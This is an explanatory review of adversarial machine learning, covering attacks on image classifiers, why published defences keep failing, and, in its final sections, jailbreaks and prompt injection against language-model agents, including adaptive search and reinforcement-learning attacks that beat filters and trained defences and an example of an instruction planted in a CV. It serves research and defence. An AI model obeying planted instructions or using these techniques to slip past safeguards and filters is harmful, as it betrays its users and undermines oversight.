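# Why attacks on neural networks outpace defences, and what shared encoders in multimodal models change

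## What are adversarial attacks and defences, and how is success measured?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. It centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the common example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but gives a different label to a second picture that people cannot tell from the first. Much of the early work concerned spam filtering and malware detection, where attackers have an obvious reason to disguise what they send. Researchers have since found the same weakness in image recognition, voice assistants and the language models behind chatbots.

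Most of the theory concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel brightnesses) and returns one label from a fixed set. Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A neural network computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one. Its loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong its output is for an input $x$ with true label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

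The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that could change, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so whatever makes a network easy to train also tends to make it easy to attack.

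### The definition and its first demonstrations

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard definition. For a natural input $x$ with true label $y$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f_\theta(x') \ne y,$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Some papers compare $f_\theta(x')$ with the model's own answer on $x$ instead of the true label. The two versions agree whenever the model had $x$ right to begin with.

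For images, the most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a pixel of brightness 120 on the usual 0 to 255 scale to anything from 112 to 128, and can change every other pixel by as much at the same time. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

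All of this assumes that a small enough change leaves the true label alone. This fails when the allowed change is large. An attacker who may shift every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, because the attacker needs a program that still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks are a "highly limited" model of real threats, but defend using them because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

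Two papers from 2013 usually get the credit for the discovery. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector computed a score $g(x)$ that was positive for malicious files. The attack started from a malicious file and followed the gradient of $g$ downhill, staying within a maximum distance of the original file. Earlier work had done this only for linear classifiers and a few others of simple shape. Biggio and colleagues extended it to support vector machines (an older family of classifiers) and small neural networks, and found the detectors easy to evade, even though in practice an attacker can only add content to a PDF file, not remove it.

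Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep image network give a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits.

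### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest way to build an adversarial example, the one-step fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The method is quick but rather crude, because the slope at the starting image may be a poor guide to the slope further out.

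Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and looks again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection that gives the method its name. Their settings for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, were a budget of 8 brightness levels, a step of 2 and seven steps. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient there, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves each pixel two levels up or down accordingly. The projection then brings any pixel that is more than 8 levels from its original value back to exactly 8 levels away, and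 the cycle repeats from the new image. A pixel that starts at its original value of 120 and always gets the same positive sign goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and stays there. Using only the sign makes sense because an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, so the other pixels may as well move just as far.

The most direct defence puts the attack inside the training. Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as

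$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most for fixed weights. The defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss under these worst-case changes as low as possible, on average over the data. In practice, each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their correct labels.

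If the inner maximum were exact, a low enough loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the network on the data used to compute that loss. PGD only approximates the maximum, and a network's loss is so irregular that there is no general guarantee the approximation is close. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but allowed that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

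### Threat models

Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, a list of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). With a malware detector, the only mistake of interest is classifying a malicious program as harmless. The budget largely defines the attacker's capabilities.

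Most of the terms for attacks describe what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may include probabilities or be just the final answer. An attacker without the weights can also build an adversarial example on a substitute model and try it on the real target. It often works there too, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits on one small network, and a smaller network misread 20.3% of them, though it made no errors on digits with somewhat stronger random noise. Substitutes also help when the target has no gradient to follow. *Wild Patterns* (2017), for instance, describes attacks on decision trees using a differentiable substitute.

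Results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, from Mądry and colleagues, show how much these assumptions matter. The budget is 8 levels throughout.

| Attack | Where the attacker computed the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | The network itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
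| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy (transfer) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy without adversarial training (transfer) | 86.0% |

Someone who had run only the last of these attacks would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows its design. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires any serious threat model to assume at least that the attacker knows the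 architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. It also does not count delay as security, so a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

A defence's robustness therefore has to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that particular defence. Existing attacks with their default settings were tuned on older defences, and they can fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. The usual reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. The attack must also stay within the perturbation budget that the defence claims to withstand. Someone who needs a budget of 16 to defeat a defence that claims robustness at 8 has learned something about its usefulness, but has not broken it.

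### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker alters each one within the budget. Strictly, an input should count only if no permitted change makes the model get it wrong, but there are too many changes to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 8 levels in either direction allows up to 17 settings for each, so the number of permitted versions of a single image can have more than 3,700 digits. Random sampling also helps little. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

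Researchers estimate robustness by running an attack and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose that a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, and that an attack then changes its answer on 35 of them, leaving 60 correct. The attack success rate, counting only the images that the model had right at the start, is 35 out of 95, or about 37%. Each of the 35 failures is proven by an altered image that the model misclassifies. The 60 remaining images show only that this attack, with these settings, did not succeed on them. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%, and could be 50% or even zero.

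Adding a second attack can never raise the bound, and can lower it even if the second attack is no stronger on average. If the second attack succeeds on only 20 images, but 8 of those are among the 60 on which the first attack failed, the bound drops to 52%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators compare attacks image by image and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

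The imbalance between attack and defence comes from what each must show. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) formalises this difference. An attack on an input $x$ succeeds if at least one input within the budget changes the model's answer, whereas the model is robust at $x$ only if every input within the budget gets the same answer as $x$. A failed search for an adversarial input therefore doesn't prove robustness unless the search was exhaustive. Establishing a lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof, which certified robustness supplies.

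A weak attack can make the upper bound much too high. In the table above, the white-box figure falls from 56.1% to 45.8% as the attack improves on the same network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared versions of PGD on 43 models trained to be robust. A well-tuned standard version with the cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, while a version that adjusts its own step size and uses a different loss function left 48.53%. Changing these two routine choices in the attack therefore lowered measured robustness by about six points. On one CIFAR-10 network, ordinary PGD was ineffective because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss came out as zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, gave a much more accurate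 estimate.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models produce text and classifiers produce labels, but people attack both in similar ways. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model processes, that diverts it from its user's task. The main difference is that in a jailbreak the user works against the developer, whereas in a prompt injection a third party works against the user.

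*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example of prompt injection. An employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, but the candidate has planted a line in the CV that instructs the model to recommend them. The model receives the employer's trusted request and the untrusted CV as one stretch of text. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, traced the problem to this blurring of data and instructions, and demonstrated such attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. The attacks can do more harm when a model can act as well as write, because a planted instruction may then lead it to send an email or delete a file. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also count some attacks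 typed in by the user as prompt injection, and call the planted kind "indirect".

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, regard jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the problem that researchers have studied in image classifiers for a decade. The comparison mostly holds, but text has no natural counterpart to $\varepsilon$, because a jailbreak need not resemble any innocent message. Attackers are constrained instead by which part of the input they control. Text is also discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly along a gradient, as they can a pixel. Gradient methods are unreliable for text, and people working by trial and error often beat them. The reasoning about upper bounds still applies. A developer who tests a defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks learns only that those attacks fail, and Nasr and colleagues complain that much of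 the field tests no further.

The claim that attacks outpace defences means that, for most proposed defences, someone soon finds an attack within the defence's own threat model that succeeds far more often than the published evaluation suggested. The claim can be true even if a few defences withstand later attacks.

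## How often have defences of image classifiers been broken, and why did they fail?

Researchers have re-tested published defences of image classifiers several times, and most of the defences failed each time. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, breaking six completely and a seventh in part. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined.

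The ICLR sample was close to a census, because it covered every accepted paper that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Tramèr and colleagues picked papers from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. They reported on every defence they picked, but thirteen out of thirteen is better evidence that a wide range of ideas fail than of how often defences fail. The broadest check comes from Croce and Hein, who ran AutoAttack, their standard suite of four attacks, on more than 50 published models. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. That is a milder result, since a model can lose ten points and still be fairly robust.

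The most common cause of failure is gradient masking. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a mismatch between the gradient at an image and the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Most of the successful attacks below worked by finding a better direction.

### Distillation and the first detectors

Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2015, is the classic case of a broken defence. They trained one network, then trained a second on the first network's output probabilities instead of the correct labels. During training, both networks divided their raw scores (one number for each class) by a constant called the temperature before applying the softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. On handwritten digits, the defence cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to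 under 0.5%.

The gradient can vanish after training, when the temperature goes back to 1. The second network has learned to produce scores that still differ clearly after division by, say, 100, but the scores are no longer divided. Suppose the true class leads a rival by 10 after division. The rival's probability is then about $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, which gives a small but usable gradient. Without the division, the lead is 1,000, and $e^{-1000}$ is far below the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The computer stores it as zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also exactly zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

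An attacker can fix this by dividing the scores by the temperature again, or by using a loss computed on the raw scores before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner used the second method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) and reported a 100% success rate against distilled networks.

The ten detectors failed for a simpler reason: they could not stop attacks designed to evade them. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to reject adversarial inputs. Standard attacks ignore the detector, so their images may well carry statistical traces that it can pick up. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten with new loss functions that penalised detection as well as rewarding a wrong label. Hardly anybody had tried such adaptive attacks before. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, almost no defences were tested against one in their own papers in 2017, but about a third were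 in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

The design of seven of the nine ICLR defences masked their gradients, an effect that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call obfuscated gradients. The table compares the accuracy under attack reported in the original papers with the accuracy under the new attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs and a much harder test than CIFAR-10.

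| Defence | Images | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons, also fell to 0% accuracy under attack, and a detection method based on distances between neighbouring inputs fell to 5%. Defense-GAN, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, which is still the main approach to have done so.

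Thermometer encoding shows how a gradient can disappear. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the brightness to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero. Just above 0.70, the seventh digit jumps from zero to one, and the slope is undefined at the jump.

The attackers' answer was a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, from the image to the loss, and a backward pass, from the loss to the pixels. BPDA runs the forward pass through the real defence. On the backward pass it replaces the awkward step with a smooth function of roughly the same shape, such as a ramp in place of a staircase. Many defences clean the image with some filter $g$ before classifying it, and since a cleaned image looks much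 like the original, the smooth replacement can simply be "no change":

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker filters the current image, computes the gradient at the filtered version, and applies it to the unfiltered one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. This method defeated JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, two of the input transformations in the table. Using the smooth replacement on the forward pass too is far less effective, and it failed completely against PixelDefend.

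In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. This was a clue that the white-box attack was too weak, because an attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training also worked less well than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy against perturbations of the same size. The combined defence did worse because the attack used in its training was too weak to improve the network's robustness much.

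Randomness causes a different problem. Random resizing and padding scales each image to a random size and then fills the border to reach a fixed one. An attacker who computes the gradient for one draw learns how to fool the network at that size and position, and the next draw undoes the work. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to average over many draws $t_i$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

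Ten random draws at each attack step gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning. The original evaluation of random resizing covered only a small, fixed set of patterns, on the grounds that a larger set was computationally "impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner optimised over the whole range of patterns and reduced accuracy to zero, even when success required the network to misclassify the image on all ten random draws.

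PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, a network that has learned what realistic images look like, to pull each input back towards a plausible image over many steps. To compute the gradient, an attacker has to work backwards through all of them. If each step halves the gradient, fifty steps shrink it by a factor of about a million billion, and if each step doubles it, it grows by the same factor. An attacker can sometimes avoid this by searching only among images that the cleaning process $g$ leaves unchanged. The attacker writes $x = h(z)$, with $h$ chosen so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and no longer has to differentiate through $g$.

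Defense-GAN's generator can itself produce adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defence's cleaning process would leave them unchanged, and accuracy on them would be 0%. Defense-GAN partly withstood attack because its actual process is imperfect and shifts those images slightly, which spoils the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

### Adaptive attacks that optimised the wrong thing

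By 2020 most defence papers included an attack of their own design, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen of the defences without new techniques. Most of the thirteen made the network no more robust. All but one of the teams agreed that the attacks on their defences worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to destroy the gradient. In each layer it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations survive, so the loss consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the slope on one plateau can't be used to predict the next. The attackers averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, which gave them the general slope of the region. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%. A version with adversarial training fell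 from 50.0% to 0.16%, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had ruined adversarial training, which works reasonably well by itself.

The original paper tested k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy, and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robustness or less. Attacks that query the defended model directly do much better, because they don't depend on how closely a copy resembles that model.

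A detector called The Odds are Odd failed for a different reason. It adds random noise to an input and measures how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes changes. For ordinary photographs, the lead should stay roughly the same. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, which produces images that the network misclassifies with abnormal confidence, and noise sharply reduces the lead. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce images right next to the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the predicted class. The detector catches both kinds of image. Its designers tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, but they kept PGD's objective, and the network's confidence on most of the resulting images was still far too high.

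What the attacker needs is an image that is wrong in an ordinary way. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered photograph $x_t$ from a different class and searched, within the budget, for a version $x'$ of the original image that minimised

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of raw scores. The altered image then gets nearly the same scores as a real picture of something else. The original paper claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Once the attackers averaged this new objective over the noise as well, it caught none, which is fewer than the genuine images it rejects by mistake.

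Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Without that property, even a perfect optimiser can fail, because the image with the highest loss may not fool the defence. BPDA and averaging help an attacker maximise a loss, but they don't ensure that the loss is consistent.

Some of the other failures were accidents. One defence took the exponential of each output and then its logarithm. The two operations cancel mathematically, but they made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing them broke the defence. Another defence, a classifier built from generative models, drew so few random samples that it misclassified normal images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

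### Sabre

Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. It filters the input and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. They reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, raised the success rate against Sabre to 100% by changing one line of the evaluation code. Diallo and Patras revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each new version.

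| Version of the code | What spoiled the gradient | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An unnecessary BPDA step threw away the filter's real gradient | Remove the step | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a slope that pointed the wrong way almost everywhere | Approximate the rounding with BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Ignore the rounding when computing gradients | 0% |
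| Fourth | Unclear, but PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The first row shows that BPDA can also hide a weakness. The filter already had a usable gradient, but the evaluation replaced it with a rough approximation.

Some of these results are better established than others. The team accepted the first break. For the second, Carlini had to train his own CIFAR-10 network, because no official one was available yet. On handwritten digits, the second version kept most of its accuracy, but attacks still succeeded 21% of the time, compared with the 13% that researchers had reported in 2017 for simply turning every pixel black or white. For the fourth version, Carlini offered the team his adversarial images to check, and by his account they declined. The team had also given him contradictory accounts of the original defence, saying first that the rounding was a necessary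 part of it and later that the version without any rounding had produced the published results.

The published figures already showed that something was wrong. Sabre's reported accuracy was about 93% at a budget of half the brightness range, where an attacker can turn any picture solid grey. On a set of spoken commands it was more accurate under PGD (95.7%) than with no attack (83.6%). *Obfuscated Gradients* had listed five such warning signs back in 2018:

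- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the five signs miss some cases of obfuscation, particularly in defences that inject noise into the network. A defence that shows any of the signs needs to be tested with a better attack, but passing the checklist is only weak evidence that a defence is sound.

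Sabre's designers replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks for each image, and had left attacks built specifically against Sabre for future work. They accepted Carlini's reasoning about the half-range budget but said no attack method was guaranteed to find the necessary changes. This is a weak defence of the figure, because an attacker with that budget can turn any image solid grey without searching.

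### A worked case: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a more thoughtful defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, and the argument over it is instructive because the attackers also made a serious mistake. The idea came partly from human eyes, which make constant tiny movements and see most of a scene at low resolution. The network receives each 32-pixel-wide image as a stack of four versions, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It also has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack that makes a network label a dog as a car often leaves those layers still registering a dog.

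A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that every layer's favourite class has a score of 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. Finally, it gives each class its $k$-th highest score, where the released code uses the third-highest. Take a small example with three layers and the second-highest score:

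| Layer | Dog, car (raw) | Dog, car (after subtraction) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3 | 0, −2 |
| B | 4, 1 | 0, −3 |
| C (fooled) | 0, 50 | −50, 0 |

A plain average of the raw scores gives 3 for dog and 18 for car, so layer C alone determines the answer. CrossMax gives 0 for dog and −2 for car, so the answer is dog. The second subtraction has no effect here because the best score for each class is already 0.

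Without any adversarial training, the reported robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, which were 5 and 9 points above the best published models. When the researchers altered an image to raise the score of some class, the changes began to look like that class to a person, which had previously been typical of robust models. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will generally be robust.

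Zhang and colleagues thought this justified taking the defence seriously, because an attack that can draw a recognisable cat must be getting some useful information from the gradient. They trained the defence from its public code and reproduced robust accuracies of 61.8% and 47.9% with AutoAttack. To test for gradient masking, they plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which vanished when they switched off the defence's randomness. They also rebuilt the network's final layer to guarantee that every test image had an adversarial example close by. When they ran the original evaluation on this modified network, it found those examples only 60% of the time.

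CrossMax was a large part of the problem. Each class's final score comes from whichever layer ranks $k$-th, and that layer changes as the attacker pushes the score up. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and described it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. It also means that the gradient keeps switching between layers. Zhang and colleagues therefore built their adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that took a plain average of the layers, and they averaged the gradient over the randomness. They then transferred the examples to the real defence and refined them there with a few more steps and several restarts. The first version of their paper reported that robust accuracy had fallen to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

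Those two figures were wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the mistake to how the attack linked its rounds. Each round correctly limited its own change to 8 brightness levels, but every round after the first started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so the changes added up. The total reached about 16 levels after two rounds and 31 after four, and could reach 160 after the full twenty, enough to obscure the picture with noise. Fort found the error in December 2024 by running the code and measuring the images. Zhang confirmed it by email, and Florian Tramèr, the senior researcher on the attack paper, apologised publicly.

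The revised version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* acknowledges the error and gives corrected results of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence therefore kept some robustness, but far less than the 62% and 48% in the standard evaluation. Jordan's *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble* provides some independent support by testing CrossMax on ten separate networks, without the multi-resolution input or the intermediate layers. Accuracy was about 77% under a direct PGD attack, but fell to 2% on adversarial examples built against an ordinary ensemble of the same networks, no better than the ordinary ensemble did.

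Fort maintains that the defence has "non-trivial" robustness. He attacked a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of the network, and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. His figure is consistent with the 14%, because the two describe different models and each is only an upper bound. It is also well below the 48% in the original paper.

Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images that had fooled the defence within the proper budget, one of a house and one of the sea, with a short list of possible labels. Most people made the same mistakes as the network, choosing road for the house and mountain for the sea. If a change of 8 levels can alter what people see in such small pictures, some of the failures in these tests are reasonable readings of an ambiguous image, and true robustness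 is higher than measured. But two images and a restricted choice of answers are very weak evidence, and Fort does not estimate how many of the successful attacks are like this.

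## Does the same pattern hold for language models, agents and game-playing systems?

Defences of language models have failed in much the same way as defences of image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences' designers had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues chose the defences for variety, so these results are not an estimate of the failure rate across the field.

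Most of the prompt-injection tests used *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment introduced by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It contains 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security tests. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as an email account, reads material containing an attacker's instructions as it works through the tasks. The attack succeeds only if the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email. AgentDojo includes a fixed set of hand-written attacks.

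### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The twelve defences fall into four types. The rates for the four filters are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type | Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
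| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | A separate model flags suspicious text | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | The same | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | The same | 90% |
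| Filtering | PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Reruns the agent on a dummy task and compares its actions | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's. That accuracy was about as high as with no defence.

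All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, keeps the best attempts and builds on them. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- A gradient method picks new words using the slope of the model's loss. They tried it only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.
- With reinforcement learning, one language model writes attacks on another, and training adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour whatever scored well.
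- A search method keeps a pool of earlier attempts, and a language model rewrites the promising ones, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- People write attacks by hand, watch what the agent does, and try again.

None of these ideas was new. The attacks were stronger because the attackers adapted them to each defence and used far more computing power.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show the largest gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% overstates Spotlighting's effect, because it was measured on a model already trained with MetaSecAlign to resist injections, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

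The results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear-cut. The fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several independent searches per scenario would raise these rates. This is plausible because results vary a lot between runs, but they did not demonstrate it.

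Filters failed because an attacker can optimise against the filter and the model at once, which is also why the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 failed. The search attack received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. A real attacker might not have that score, but anyone can run three of the four filters on their own computer, and only Model Armor is proprietary. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also remove a lot of genuine text.

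The training-based defences repeated a mistake from the early work on images by training the model to resist a set of attacks prepared in advance. Adversarial training of image classifiers works better because the attacks change as the network does. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat the text defences mostly by imitating messages from the system's operator.

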